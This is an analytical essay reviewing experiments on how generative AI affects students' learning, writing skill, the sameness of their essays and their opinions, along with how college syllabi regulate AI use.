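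Self-reported depth is a weak measure. At Middlebury, students with AI scored higher than the others on the tests but did not rate their own knowledge any higher. Stronger evidence comes from the advice that Melumad and Yun's participants wrote based on what they had learned, which 1,501 other people rated without knowing how the writers had studied. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025), these readers found the advice from chatbot users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. The participants had little reason to work hard, though. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on how good the advice was, and some were only imagining that they had to advise a friend.

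Few experiments have followed students for longer than a week or two. *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (maroffo, 2026) reports that in Barcaui's trial, Brazilian business undergraduates who studied AI concepts with unrestricted use of ChatGPT remembered 0.68 SD less 45 days later. That would be a serious loss, but the trial covered only one group of students and one topic. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports almost no difference in a 2023 experiment in which 50 undergraduates wrote an unaided essay two weeks after practising with or without AI. Average scores were about 6, and the margin of error ran from 1.6 points in favour of the AI group to 1.1 points against it, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

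### Two years of homework in China

The largest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), analysed 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary students in one county in central China. The students could use any AI tool they liked, and those who used AI reported when they had started. The study compared how their results changed after that month with changes among students who never used it.

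Six months after students started using AI, they spent an average of 45 minutes on a homework assignment, down from 64, and their homework scores had risen by 18 percent. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly. After two years, they were down 24 percent for high school and 18 percent for college. The losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography (27 percent) and smallest in Chinese (9 percent).

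Most of these students seem to have delegated their homework to AI. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished their assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest students without AI. These fast users got high marks for homework but low marks in exams. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. These slower users had not been better students beforehand, but they may have been more interested or had stricter parents.

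The study was not a randomised experiment, and the size of the effect is hard to believe. A 20 percent fall is 1.4 standard deviations of students' average score across subjects. In mathematics, scores fell by a similar percentage but were more spread out, so the fall was 0.84 standard deviations. The time saved on homework was only 5 or 6 percent of a student's weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues accept that the students were probably outsourcing other schoolwork too.

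The researchers estimate that by February 2023, exam scores had fallen by about 25 percent among students who had started using AI five months earlier. Those students would have started in September 2022, but ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November. Either some students misremembered when they started or they were using much weaker tools, and neither explanation fits well with such a large and immediate loss.

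Still, there is good reason to believe that AI use lowered scores, though the size of the effect is much less certain. Before they started using AI, the students who went on to use it had almost the same exam results as the others. Those who then used it for an hour a week or less lost about 5 percent, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 percent.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what students do with the time AI saves. The Middlebury students without AI improved by 1.02 SD during the session, and AI access added 0.28 SD. If learning were proportional to study time, a student with AI could stop about seven minutes early, a saving of 22 percent, and still know as much as a student without it. The Chinese students cut their homework time by 30 percent. This calculation is crude, since students probably learn more in the first few minutes of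 study than in the last few, but it shows how they could learn more per minute with AI and still end up knowing less.

What AI replaces also matters. AI did best when students used it in addition to their usual work and worst when they used it instead of that work. At Middlebury, students with AI still had the introductory text, the web and an essay to write. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the chatbot replaced searching, and in England it replaced note-taking.

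How students use AI probably matters too. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned some students to use the same tool more like a tutor, and in four of them those students did better on later tests. In the best known, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high school students either ordinary GPT-4 or a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. On an unaided mathematics exam, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 SD below those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hint version scored about the same as those without AI.

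Advising students to use AI well may not be enough. Franco and colleagues (2026) gave written guidance to some students who were learning Esperanto with ChatGPT. They pasted in fewer of the practice questions than students without the guidance, but did no better on the exam. It is also unclear whether students should always have to start without AI. Fischer and colleagues (2025) had students in Berlin study economics with an AI tutor. Students who could use it from the beginning gained 0.34 SD over those with only the textbook, while those who first had to read alone for ten minutes gained a statistically insignificant 0.13 SD. This gives some reason to doubt that writers should have to start alone, although reading a textbook is a different task from forming an argument.

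Students can't easily judge how AI affects their learning. Most students surveyed for *Generative AI in Higher Education* believed that AI improved their learning. In the Middlebury experiment, students without access to AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. The English pupils rated the chatbot more helpful than taking notes, and more of them preferred it, although they learned less with it.

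### Slightly less writing, slightly more learning

In the Middlebury study, students who spent a little less time writing learned a little more. This seems to be weak evidence against the writing-as-thinking argument, because the difference in writing time was under two minutes and everyone still had to submit an essay. The extra reading may not have caused the gain either, since ChatGPT's explanations could have helped students however they spent their time. Contractor and Reyes's model does not test the argument, because they assume that writing produces knowledge.

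The result is evidence against the claim that composing teaches a subject better than other activities do. When students with a good source of explanations spent some of their writing time reading instead, their test scores were no lower, and their later essays didn't seem to be any worse. This is consistent with experiments from before ChatGPT in which students learned no more from writing essays than from typing out what they remembered. A history or biology teacher who assigns an essay mainly to teach the material has no strong reason to object if students ask AI to explain it.

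In the English experiment, pupils who had a chatbot to explain the passage learned less from it than pupils who wrote their own notes. Explanations seem to be a poor replacement for working with the material, though that work doesn't have to be an essay.

There is much less evidence on students who have AI do all the composing. The seven delegators at Middlebury are too few to settle the question, and the Chinese students were delegating homework in every subject, most of it not essays. It seems likely that students who have AI write their essays and spend the saved time on something else learn less about the topic, mainly because they also read less. That would be a good reason to worry about delegation, but the loss would come as much from studying less as from writing less.

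None of these tests was designed to detect the kind of discovery the student made while revising his thesis about *Antigone*. The Middlebury graders scored the later essays for accuracy, evidence, relevance, organisation and style, but not for whether a student had reached a view of her own or could defend it against an objection. To find that out, researchers would have to assign some students to write and others to delegate, give both groups the same time to study, and then question them about their arguments. Contractor and Reyes let students decide how to use ChatGPT, so their experiment was realistic but did not answer this question.

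## Do students who write with AI become weaker writers?

A student can learn a lot about carbon capture with a chatbot's help without learning to write. A biology teacher might accept that, but first-year composition exists mainly to teach writing, so its teachers need to know whether students who have written with AI can still write well without it.

The quality of work students produce with AI doesn't show how well they can write without it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 573 consultants, some of whom got ChatGPT and training in how to use it. Those consultants did better than the others on three data science tasks outside their usual work. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions. Wiles and colleagues compare the software to an exoskeleton, a frame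 that adds to people's strength while they wear it.

Writing skills could weaken in the same way, since people who let AI word their sentences get less practice. But they also see what they were trying to say written better than they could have written it, and people learn a good deal from examples.

### Practising on cover letters

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared these two effects in three experiments with about 7,200 adults recruited online. Everyone first spent two minutes editing a badly written cover letter. They then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and making a text easy to navigate, and practiced on another letter. The AI tool instantly rewrote a letter according to the same principles. At the end, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting switched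 off.

In the first experiment, some people practised with the tool, some practised alone and some not at all. Those with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those practising alone, finished slightly sooner (3.7 minutes against 4.2) and said they had tried less hard. Nearly all of them (95 percent) changed at least one thing in what the tool produced. The group that practised with the tool later wrote better letters without AI, and was still 0.41 SD ahead a day later. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65 percent predicted that practising alone would teach more.

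The second experiment compared the tool with a Google search for tips and with help from 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience. In the third, one group looked at a letter that AI had rewritten but did no practice. The table shows the first-named group's lead in standard deviations.

| Comparison | During practice | Unaided, same day | Unaided, a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool against practising alone (first experiment) | – | 0.38 | 0.41 |
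| AI tool against no practice (first experiment) | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| AI tool against editors' help (second experiment) | 0.76 | 0.20 | – |
| AI tool against Google search (second experiment) | 1.03 | 0.46 | – |
| AI tool against practising alone (third experiment) | 1.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| AI example against practising alone (third experiment) | – | 0.37 | 0.32 |

These are large, preregistered experiments, and the main result appeared twice. It is hard to maintain after them that less effort always means less learning. (It is unclear how many people took the later test in the first experiment. The text gives a response rate of 87 percent, but a chart of the results counts 1,294 people, or 58 percent. Dropout was about equal across the groups, so this probably matters little.)

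The comparison with practising alone is a weak test, though, because people who practised alone wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised. Few teachers would expect four minutes of rewriting, with hardly any guidance, to improve anyone's prose. The experiments did not compare AI with a composition course, which offers months of practice with an instructor's comments.

The scoring also favoured the tool. Lira and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, rate each letter on the five principles the tool was built to apply. Its ratings matched those of two human readers about as well as the readers matched each other, so the scores measure something real but narrow. The researchers also showed other people pairs of letters and asked which applicant they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI were chosen 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent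 for those who had practised alone. In the second experiment, the AI and editor groups tied at 51 percent. The tool's small lead over the editors in the scores may only mean that it stuck more closely to the marking scheme.

### What an example can teach

People who only looked at an AI-written letter spent about three minutes less than those who practised alone, and they improved as much as those who had used the tool. Lira and colleagues think AI teaches well because it produces good examples that fit what a learner needs at that moment. But the letter these people saw was a rewrite of one the researchers had supplied, not of their own writing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that examples need to be tailored to each learner, and giving a whole class the same letter might work as well.

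That is close to how colleges taught composition before the process movement, and the result supports bringing back model texts more than it supports giving every student a chatbot.

This finding may not carry over to college essays. The five principles concern visible features such as length, headings and bullet points, and one good letter shows all of them. A finished essay about *Antigone* shows its thesis and structure, but not the awkward speech in the play that made the writer give up an earlier thesis. Lira and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it.

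An experiment on fractions fits that explanation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 problems, and 191 of them had an AI assistant that gave a solution if they typed "answer?". Once the assistant was removed, they did worse than the others and gave up more readily. They had seen plenty of correct answers, but people learn little about adding fractions from seeing an answer such as 3/8.

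The cover-letter experiments support showing first-year students a good example after teaching them what to look for in it. Weaker writers gained about as much as stronger ones, although roughly three-quarters of the participants already had college degrees. The experiments are much weaker evidence about students who have AI draft their essays every week, because participants used the tool only once, on a letter that didn't require them to do research or work out an argument.

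### Three months with patent lawyers

A longer study of professionals, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. A patent application describes an invention and defines the legal protection its owner wants, so a badly chosen word can be expensive. Two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random, could use an AI drafting assistant from Google. The study's preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), also gave this group training in how to use the assistant, so the results reflect both the tool and the training.

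In Nordqvist (2026), *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, all participants drafted patents from simulated inventors' notes after 10 days and again after 90. Attorneys at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The AI group's drafts were 0.34 SD better the first time and 0.38 SD the second.

After 90 days, the lawyers also reviewed an application without AI, and the results depended on experience. Among lawyers with at least seven years in practice, those who had used AI did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Junior lawyers showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong scores and more weak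 ones among the juniors. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer," as quoted in Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (2026).

The finding about juniors rests on the 24 who took the unaided test, only seven of whom had worked without AI. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 0.9 SD in either direction, so AI could have helped juniors as much as it helped seniors, or seriously harmed them. About a third of the original 133 lawyers did not complete the study. Google funded it and employs six of its seven authors, and the firms draft patents for Google. These ties are a reason to be wary of the favourable results, but they hardly explain an unfavourable one about juniors.

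The unaided test also measured how well the lawyers reviewed text. Lawyers who draft with AI presumably spend much of their time checking text they did not write, which is good practice for such a test. It did not measure whether they could still write an application from scratch, which is what a composition teacher would want to know first.

Autor argues that the senior lawyers could learn from what the AI produced because they already had a mental model of good work. This is plausible, but experience doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from AI. The endoscopists whose detection rates dropped after they got an AI tool were experienced too. If Autor is right, first-year students would probably struggle to learn from AI output, since even a junior patent lawyer has a law degree and knows far more about legal drafting than most freshmen know about academic essays.

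This seems to conflict with the cover-letter experiments, in which weaker writers gained as much as anyone. Those writers may have gained because they had just had a lesson on the five principles, which gave them a short list of things to notice in the AI's version. A junior lawyer may not see what makes a draft competent. If so, how much novices learn from AI text may depend a lot on what a teacher has taught them beforehand. No experiment here tested that directly.

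### Inside writing courses

Studies of real writing courses involve the students and the kind of work in question, but so far they show more about how students use AI than about how it affects their writing.

The pilot sections where students marked AI text in blue were at Boston University. Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, analysed 50 papers and 44 chat logs. AI wrote only 8.2 percent of the words, far less than the half that the rules allowed. Of 290 prompts, 18.6 percent asked ChatGPT to write something new, while 24.5 percent asked it to revise and 23.8 percent asked it to explain. (Anson and Cole's summary, which gives 93 percent as the share of students who used no complete AI paragraph, misreads the study. The figure is the share of the AI text that did not come as whole paragraphs.)

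In these papers, students writing in a foreign language inserted less AI text than their classmates (5.2 percent of their words, compared with 9.8 percent), although teachers often assume they rely on AI most. These students also used very few AI-written summaries and seldom asked ChatGPT to explain a reading.

This is a useful corrective, but it may not mean that students writing in a foreign language relied on AI less. The instructors told students to mark in blue the text ChatGPT had composed, but not their own text that it had helped revise. Students writing in a foreign language asked for revisions about twice as often as the others (27 percent of prompts against 13), so much of the help they got would not have been marked. Revision is also the help that matters most for their skills, because wording English sentences is part of what they are trying to learn. The comparison is further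 limited because only 13 of the students were writing in a foreign language.

Madsen Hardy and colleagues had no control group and did not assess the quality of the papers. The students had signed up knowing that the sections would experiment with AI, their own instructors ran the study, and 39 of the 89 enrolled did not take part. The study shows that students with permission, guidance and an interested teacher can be restrained in their use of AI. It was not designed to test whether they became better or worse writers.

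Gurney and Busteed (2026), in *Embedding ChatGPT and process writing in academic writing*, had students compare writing with and without AI in a four-week course at the University of Waikato in New Zealand. Each student rewrote a draft that ChatGPT produced from the teachers' prompts, checking its content and finding sources for it. Each then wrote an argument on another topic without AI and reflected on both tasks. Gurney and Busteed sorted 35 of these reflections into themes. They had no control group and did not measure writing skill. The two tasks also called for different kinds of text, so any contrast between them might have come from the assignments rather than the use of AI.

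Many students wrote that they liked starting from a draft instead of a blank page, and two who spoke English as an additional language valued the drafts as models of formal prose. Others found that a finished draft made the work harder. One complained of having to write "backwards", doing the research after the text already existed. Another wrote that ChatGPT's version "made my mind only think of writing it the way I had already seen." Several did not know enough about the topic to judge whether the draft was good.

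Autor describes this last difficulty among junior lawyers. Rewriting an AI draft is harder for beginners than it looks, because a student has to know what a good paragraph would contain before she can see what the draft is missing. Some students also reported feeling more confident, which they mostly credited to the lessons on planning and drafting. Confidence is an uncertain guide to skill anyway, as the small Korean study of self-efficacy showed.

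*Incorporating generative AI into a writing-intensive undergraduate course without off-loading learning* (Tate, Harnick-Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at the University of California, Irvine, to build tutoring into the software. The tool, PapyrusAI, starts each conversation with a prompt that tells the model to ask the student questions instead of simply writing for them. Teachers can choose which kinds of help to allow for each assignment. Students also have to move any AI text into their own document by hand, a small inconvenience the designers intended.

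Over a year of engineering writing classes, Tate and colleagues observed lessons, interviewed teachers and students, and collected student work. They concluded that students should think before they turn to AI, question its first answer and reflect on how they used it. This advice is sensible, and observation and interviews are good ways to find promising methods, but they can't show that students who follow the advice write better without AI.

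### Feedback on a student's own draft

Many writing teachers find AI easiest to accept when it comments on drafts. The student still does the composing, and gets feedback more often than an instructor with dozens of papers to read can give it. The second cover-letter experiment comes close to testing this use. Participants wrote a letter by themselves and revised it the next day with either the AI tool or an editor's response, and those who had used AI did slightly better on the final unaided test.

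The tool rewrote the letter without commenting on it, while the editors returned both a new version and written advice, so the experiment can't separate the value of comments from the value of seeing one's own letter improved. The difference matters a great deal in a course. A student who reads "your second paragraph doesn't support the thesis" has to work out how to fix it, and receiving a better second paragraph removes that work. Comments and rewrites are also hard to keep apart in practice. The Norwegian pupils, for example, asked chatbots for feedback and got finished revisions.

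The quality of AI editing depends on what the writer asks for. Anson and Cole describe an experiment in which Janssen and colleagues compared ChatGPT with three experienced Dutch editors on four business letters and emails. When asked only to make a text reader-friendly, ChatGPT introduced factual errors. When the prompt specified a reading level, it made no factual errors and matched the editors on readability measures, though the editors were still better at judging tone and context. Writers who know what kind of revision a text needs will get more useful help, and first-year students are often still learning to recognize that.

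### The missing semester

A direct test would randomly assign first-year students to a semester with or without a particular use of AI and have them all write an unaided essay at the start and end. None of the course studies did this. Anson and Cole wrote in 2026 that there was "no significant longitudinal research" on how AI affects writers as they develop over years of schooling, and they called for experiments comparing what students learn with and without AI.

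In a 12-week study, Liao gave Taiwanese children in grades 3 to 5 an AI companion for their handwritten diaries. Their entries became longer and more coherent while they had its help, but Liao mainly measured the children's interest in writing, not how well they could write without it.

A proper trial would need about 400 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. It would need more if researchers assigned whole classes instead of individuals, since classmates share a teacher. Large universities have that many students in first-year writing. A bigger obstacle is keeping the comparison group away from AI for fifteen weeks, when nearly all students already use it. Researchers could more easily compare two kinds of use, such as having AI comment on drafts and having it rewrite them, and that would probably be more helpful to teachers.

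The evidence doesn't yet show whether writing with AI makes students weaker writers. The Middlebury students wrote slightly better unaided essays a week after using AI, but one session is too short to build or erode a skill that takes years to acquire. The fear of decline is most reasonable for students who regularly have AI write for them, and none of these studies followed such students long enough to find out whether their writing gets worse.

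### More A grades

Students' grades seem to be rising, though they might be expected to fall if students were becoming weaker writers. In a study of more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university, Igor Chirikov found that A grades rose in courses exposed to AI.

This does not show that students' skills have declined or improved. Suppose that 30 students out of 100 used to get an A for a take-home essay, and that chatbots now lift another 30 to the same standard. An A now places a student somewhere in the top 60 instead of the top 30, so anyone reading her transcript learns less about her than before, even if all 100 students write just as well as they used to.

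The same rise would appear whether the extra 30 students had learned to write better from AI's examples or had stopped learning and were handing in a chatbot's work. In the Chinese homework study, homework marks rose while exam scores fell. In the third cover-letter experiment, people using the AI tool were 1.22 SD ahead during practice but only 0.34 SD ahead once they had to write alone. A teacher who graded only the practice letters would have correctly concluded that the tool helped people learn, but would have overestimated the benefit more than threefold.

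## Does AI change what students argue and how they sound?

If students form their views by writing, AI could change which conclusions they reach as well as how well they write. Grades may not show a change in conclusions, because two students can get the same grade for opposite ones. Researchers have studied whether AI makes essays more alike and whether it changes writers' opinions. Either effect can happen without the other. A whole class could hand in nearly the same essay on *Antigone* without anyone believing it, and a student could write a distinctive essay defending a view picked up from a chatbot.

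### How to measure whether texts are alike

Like the Middlebury experiment, most of these studies use a program called an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, or vector. Developers train the model to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which they calculate by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths.

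Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose one essay has the vector (3, 4) and another has (4, 3). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has a length of 5, so we divide by 5 × 5 to get a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A third essay with the vector (4, −3) would score 0 against the first. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

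These scores have no fixed unit, so a 0.5 from one embedding model can't be compared with a 0.5 from another. They also don't show whether two essays share a subject, a phrase or a line of reasoning. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly measured variety in words and ideas and neglected structural features such as depth of argument.

### Favourite foods and admissions essays

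*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks off. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key. In this group, AI supplied about 53 percent of the Indian participants' text and 42 percent of the Americans'.

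The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts from the same country also became more alike, though by less. The Indian writers moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the Americans moved towards the Indians'. Essays about Diwali written without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those written with it tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

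AI changed more than the choice of subject. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to predict a writer's country. Its accuracy on the emails alone fell from 83 percent when people wrote without AI to 60 percent when they wrote with it. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because AI reduced errors by about the same amount in both countries.

The statistics make these results look more certain than they are. The main test treats every pair of texts as a separate observation, so 118 people produce almost 7,000 Indian–American pairs, and one unusual writer affects more than a hundred of those pairs. The texts could also be as short as 50 words, far shorter than a college essay.

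In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay were closer in meaning, and so were essays by different applicants. Raters still found the later essays more creative, apparently because of the vocabulary. Agarwal and colleagues also found that their Indian writers used a more varied vocabulary with AI, while their texts became more alike. Teachers could easily mistake varied vocabulary for original thinking.

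Moon and colleagues could not tell which applicants had used AI, and their comparison could also reflect other changes from the same years. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, and many colleges then rewrote their essay questions. The ruling and the new questions could have contributed to the shift, which was strongest among minority applicants. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations.

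Three controlled experiments give better evidence that AI is a cause of changes in students' ideas and wording. According to To Vima, students uploaded essays from before 2022 and had AI either revise them or write new ones. Both uses of AI made the vocabulary more varied and the ideas less varied, but the revised essays differed more from each other than the generated ones did.

### Why the Middlebury essays did not converge

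At Middlebury, by contrast, access to AI did not make students' essays more alike. The margin of error allows for an increase in similarity of at most about 0.017, a quarter of the difference in similarity between essays on the same question and essays on different questions about the same topic. AI access therefore probably didn't make the essays much more alike, at least in ways that embeddings can detect.

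*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* suggests that the type of task explains why its result differs from those of studies on customer-support replies and creative tasks. In Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, for example, AI's ideas made people's short stories more alike. Support questions have correct answers, and people who are brainstorming may settle on the same AI suggestions, while an analytical essay allows many good responses.

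This can't be the whole explanation, because "what is your favourite food?" allows even more responses, and AI still made those texts more alike. Where writers get their material may matter more. Middlebury students with the same topic received the same introductory reading, and their essays resembled it (0.81) slightly more than other essays on the same question (0.79). A chatbot could do little to make essays more alike when they already drew on the same facts. Texts about people's own lives differ more to begin with, and a generic suggestion can replace a detail that nobody else would have included.

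The amount of AI text differed too. It made up about half the words in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, while most of the Middlebury students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. An experiment would have to vary the task and the type of help independently to tell these explanations apart. For now, it seems reasonable to worry more about sameness in personal essays and drafts that students delegate to AI than in research essays by students who use AI as a tutor.

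### When an edit changes the argument

AI can also change what a text argues without changing the writer's opinion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on each one. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and compared the results.

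The students' revisions moved each essay's vector a fairly short distance, and in many directions. The models' revisions moved the vectors farther and in a common direction, even when the models were told to fix only the grammar. One student had argued against the cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." A model asked to fix the grammar changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion that America isn't ready, so a student checking only for grammar corrections might not notice.

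The models had also received the expert's comments on content, which may have led them to do more than correct grammar. But a student who pastes a teacher's comments into a chatbot along with a draft gives it the same mixed instructions.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who used AI heavily left the question open nearly 70 percent more often. But people chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let AI write the essay.

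Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found a shift in the other direction. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions and then edit AI versions until these reflected their opinions. Readers who didn't know which version was which thought the AI-assisted writers held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and were more confident (by 7.8 points). The two findings may be compatible, because a chatbot given only a question may set out both sides, while one that knows the writer's position may argue for it more forcefully than the writer would.

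The writers changed only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and they preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. The AI version may have put what they already thought into better words, or they may have changed their view slightly after reading it. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across to readers, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

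### Writing with a slanted assistant

To find out whether AI changes writers' own opinions, researchers have to ask about those opinions separately from the text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment to do so, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

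People who wrote about social media with a slanted AI assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue for its side in their posts. Convenience explains some of this, since those who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But in a later survey, 45 percent of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted towards the assistant's side by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

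Most people didn't notice the assistant's slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with it, only 30 percent objected that its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), the study in which Bhat and colleagues described "reactive writing", people said they felt in control because they could delete any suggestion. They can, but by then the assistant has already influenced which idea they are considering.

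This matters for the argument that writing is a way of thinking, because changing one's mind is supposed to be part of writing. The student who revised his thesis about *Antigone* changed his mind because he found a problem in his own reasoning, whereas someone who drifts towards an assistant's view without noticing has had no such reason. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that this drift could happen when people with no firm opinion infer what they think from what they have just written.

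Their experiment had two important limits. They didn't ask for participants' opinions before the task, and they deliberately chose a strong slant. A follow-up by a Cornell team, published in March 2026, dealt with the first limit. It covered issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. For the second of its two experiments, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand, Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the comparison group did not move.

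Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to argue against social media, so whatever leanings they have will probably shift opinions less than those instructions would. In a literature course, the more likely risk is that a chatbot gives every student the most common reading of a play.

### Do the effects last, and do warnings help?

Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions minutes after people finished writing. The best evidence on how long AI's influence lasts comes from conversations in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately, but by only 1.9 points when researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later. If opinions picked up while writing fade at a similar rate, one assignment will have little lasting effect on what students think. This may not apply to students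 who write with the same assistant every week, because none of these experiments tested repeated use of that kind.

Warnings have done little to help writers. In the 2026 follow-up, people's opinions shifted just as much when researchers told them about the assistant's bias, whether before or after the task, as when they didn't. Röttger and colleagues tried a pop-up warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, which most writers had said they would dislike. The warning had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

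Warnings can work in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people making decisions with an AI system's help picked up less of its bias after being warned about its mistakes. This may be because people can check a recommendation for mistakes, while a one-sided argument may contain none. So a line in a syllabus saying that AI can be biased is unlikely to protect students' opinions. Asking students to write down their view and reasons before they open a chatbot might do more, since they could at least see afterwards whether their view had changed.

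### Whose voice was it before?

Teachers also worry that students will stop sounding like themselves. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that AI help can hide traces of culture, region and emotion in a person's writing. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, readers were much more likely to take AI-assisted writers for educated native speakers of English. The writers who had sounded least confident changed the most.

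Some students would welcome that change. A multilingual student whose ideas get less attention because of her phrasing may care more about having them read fairly than about keeping that phrasing. In the same study, writers were happy for AI to make their writing clearer but not to distort their opinions.

Schools were standardising prose long before ChatGPT, so it is also unfair to compare AI-assisted essays with a pure student voice. Teachers hand out model essays, templates and grading criteria, and for decades composition courses consisted largely of imitation. To Vima points out that admissions essays already followed a template of adversity, resilience and growth, which AI amplifies. Some families also paid for help with essays. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that AI could narrow the gap in who gets such help but open another in how much students benefit from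 it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks student writing used to be free of outside influence, but it doesn't fully explain the experimental results. The essays Moon and colleagues collected from before ChatGPT already reflected templates and paid advice, and later ones were even more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues compared revisions that students and language models made from the same expert comments, and the students' revisions were more varied. However, one round of comments is a much weaker influence than a semester with a teacher who likes five-paragraph essays.

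A better test would randomly assign students to write with AI, a model essay, a human tutor or no help, then compare their essays and opinions. Colleges could also compare papers they already have. A teacher's template should make essays more alike within that teacher's class, while a widely used chatbot should make them more alike across classes and colleges whose teachers have never met. If essays from different classes have grown more alike since 2022 on assignments that haven't changed, teachers' habits would be a poor explanation.

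## Which writing courses ban AI, and on what grounds?

Individual instructors often decide whether students may use AI, so the rules are scattered across thousands of syllabi. *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026) tracks how these rules have changed, using a language model to classify 31,692 syllabi from 2021 to 2025, all from one large public university in Texas. Instructors there responded to ChatGPT with highly restrictive policies, then relaxed them in every field except the arts and humanities, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026). First-year composition usually belongs to an English department, so it probably falls within that exception, though the arts and humanities also include other fields, such as philosophy and music.

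The rules depend heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of policies mentioning it that forbid AI |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning or problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding or technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

These percentages don't describe all courses. An instructor who dislikes AI-written drafts has good reason to mention drafting, while one who doesn't mind AI correcting commas may mention proofreading only to reassure students. This could explain some of the gap between 79 and 17 percent.

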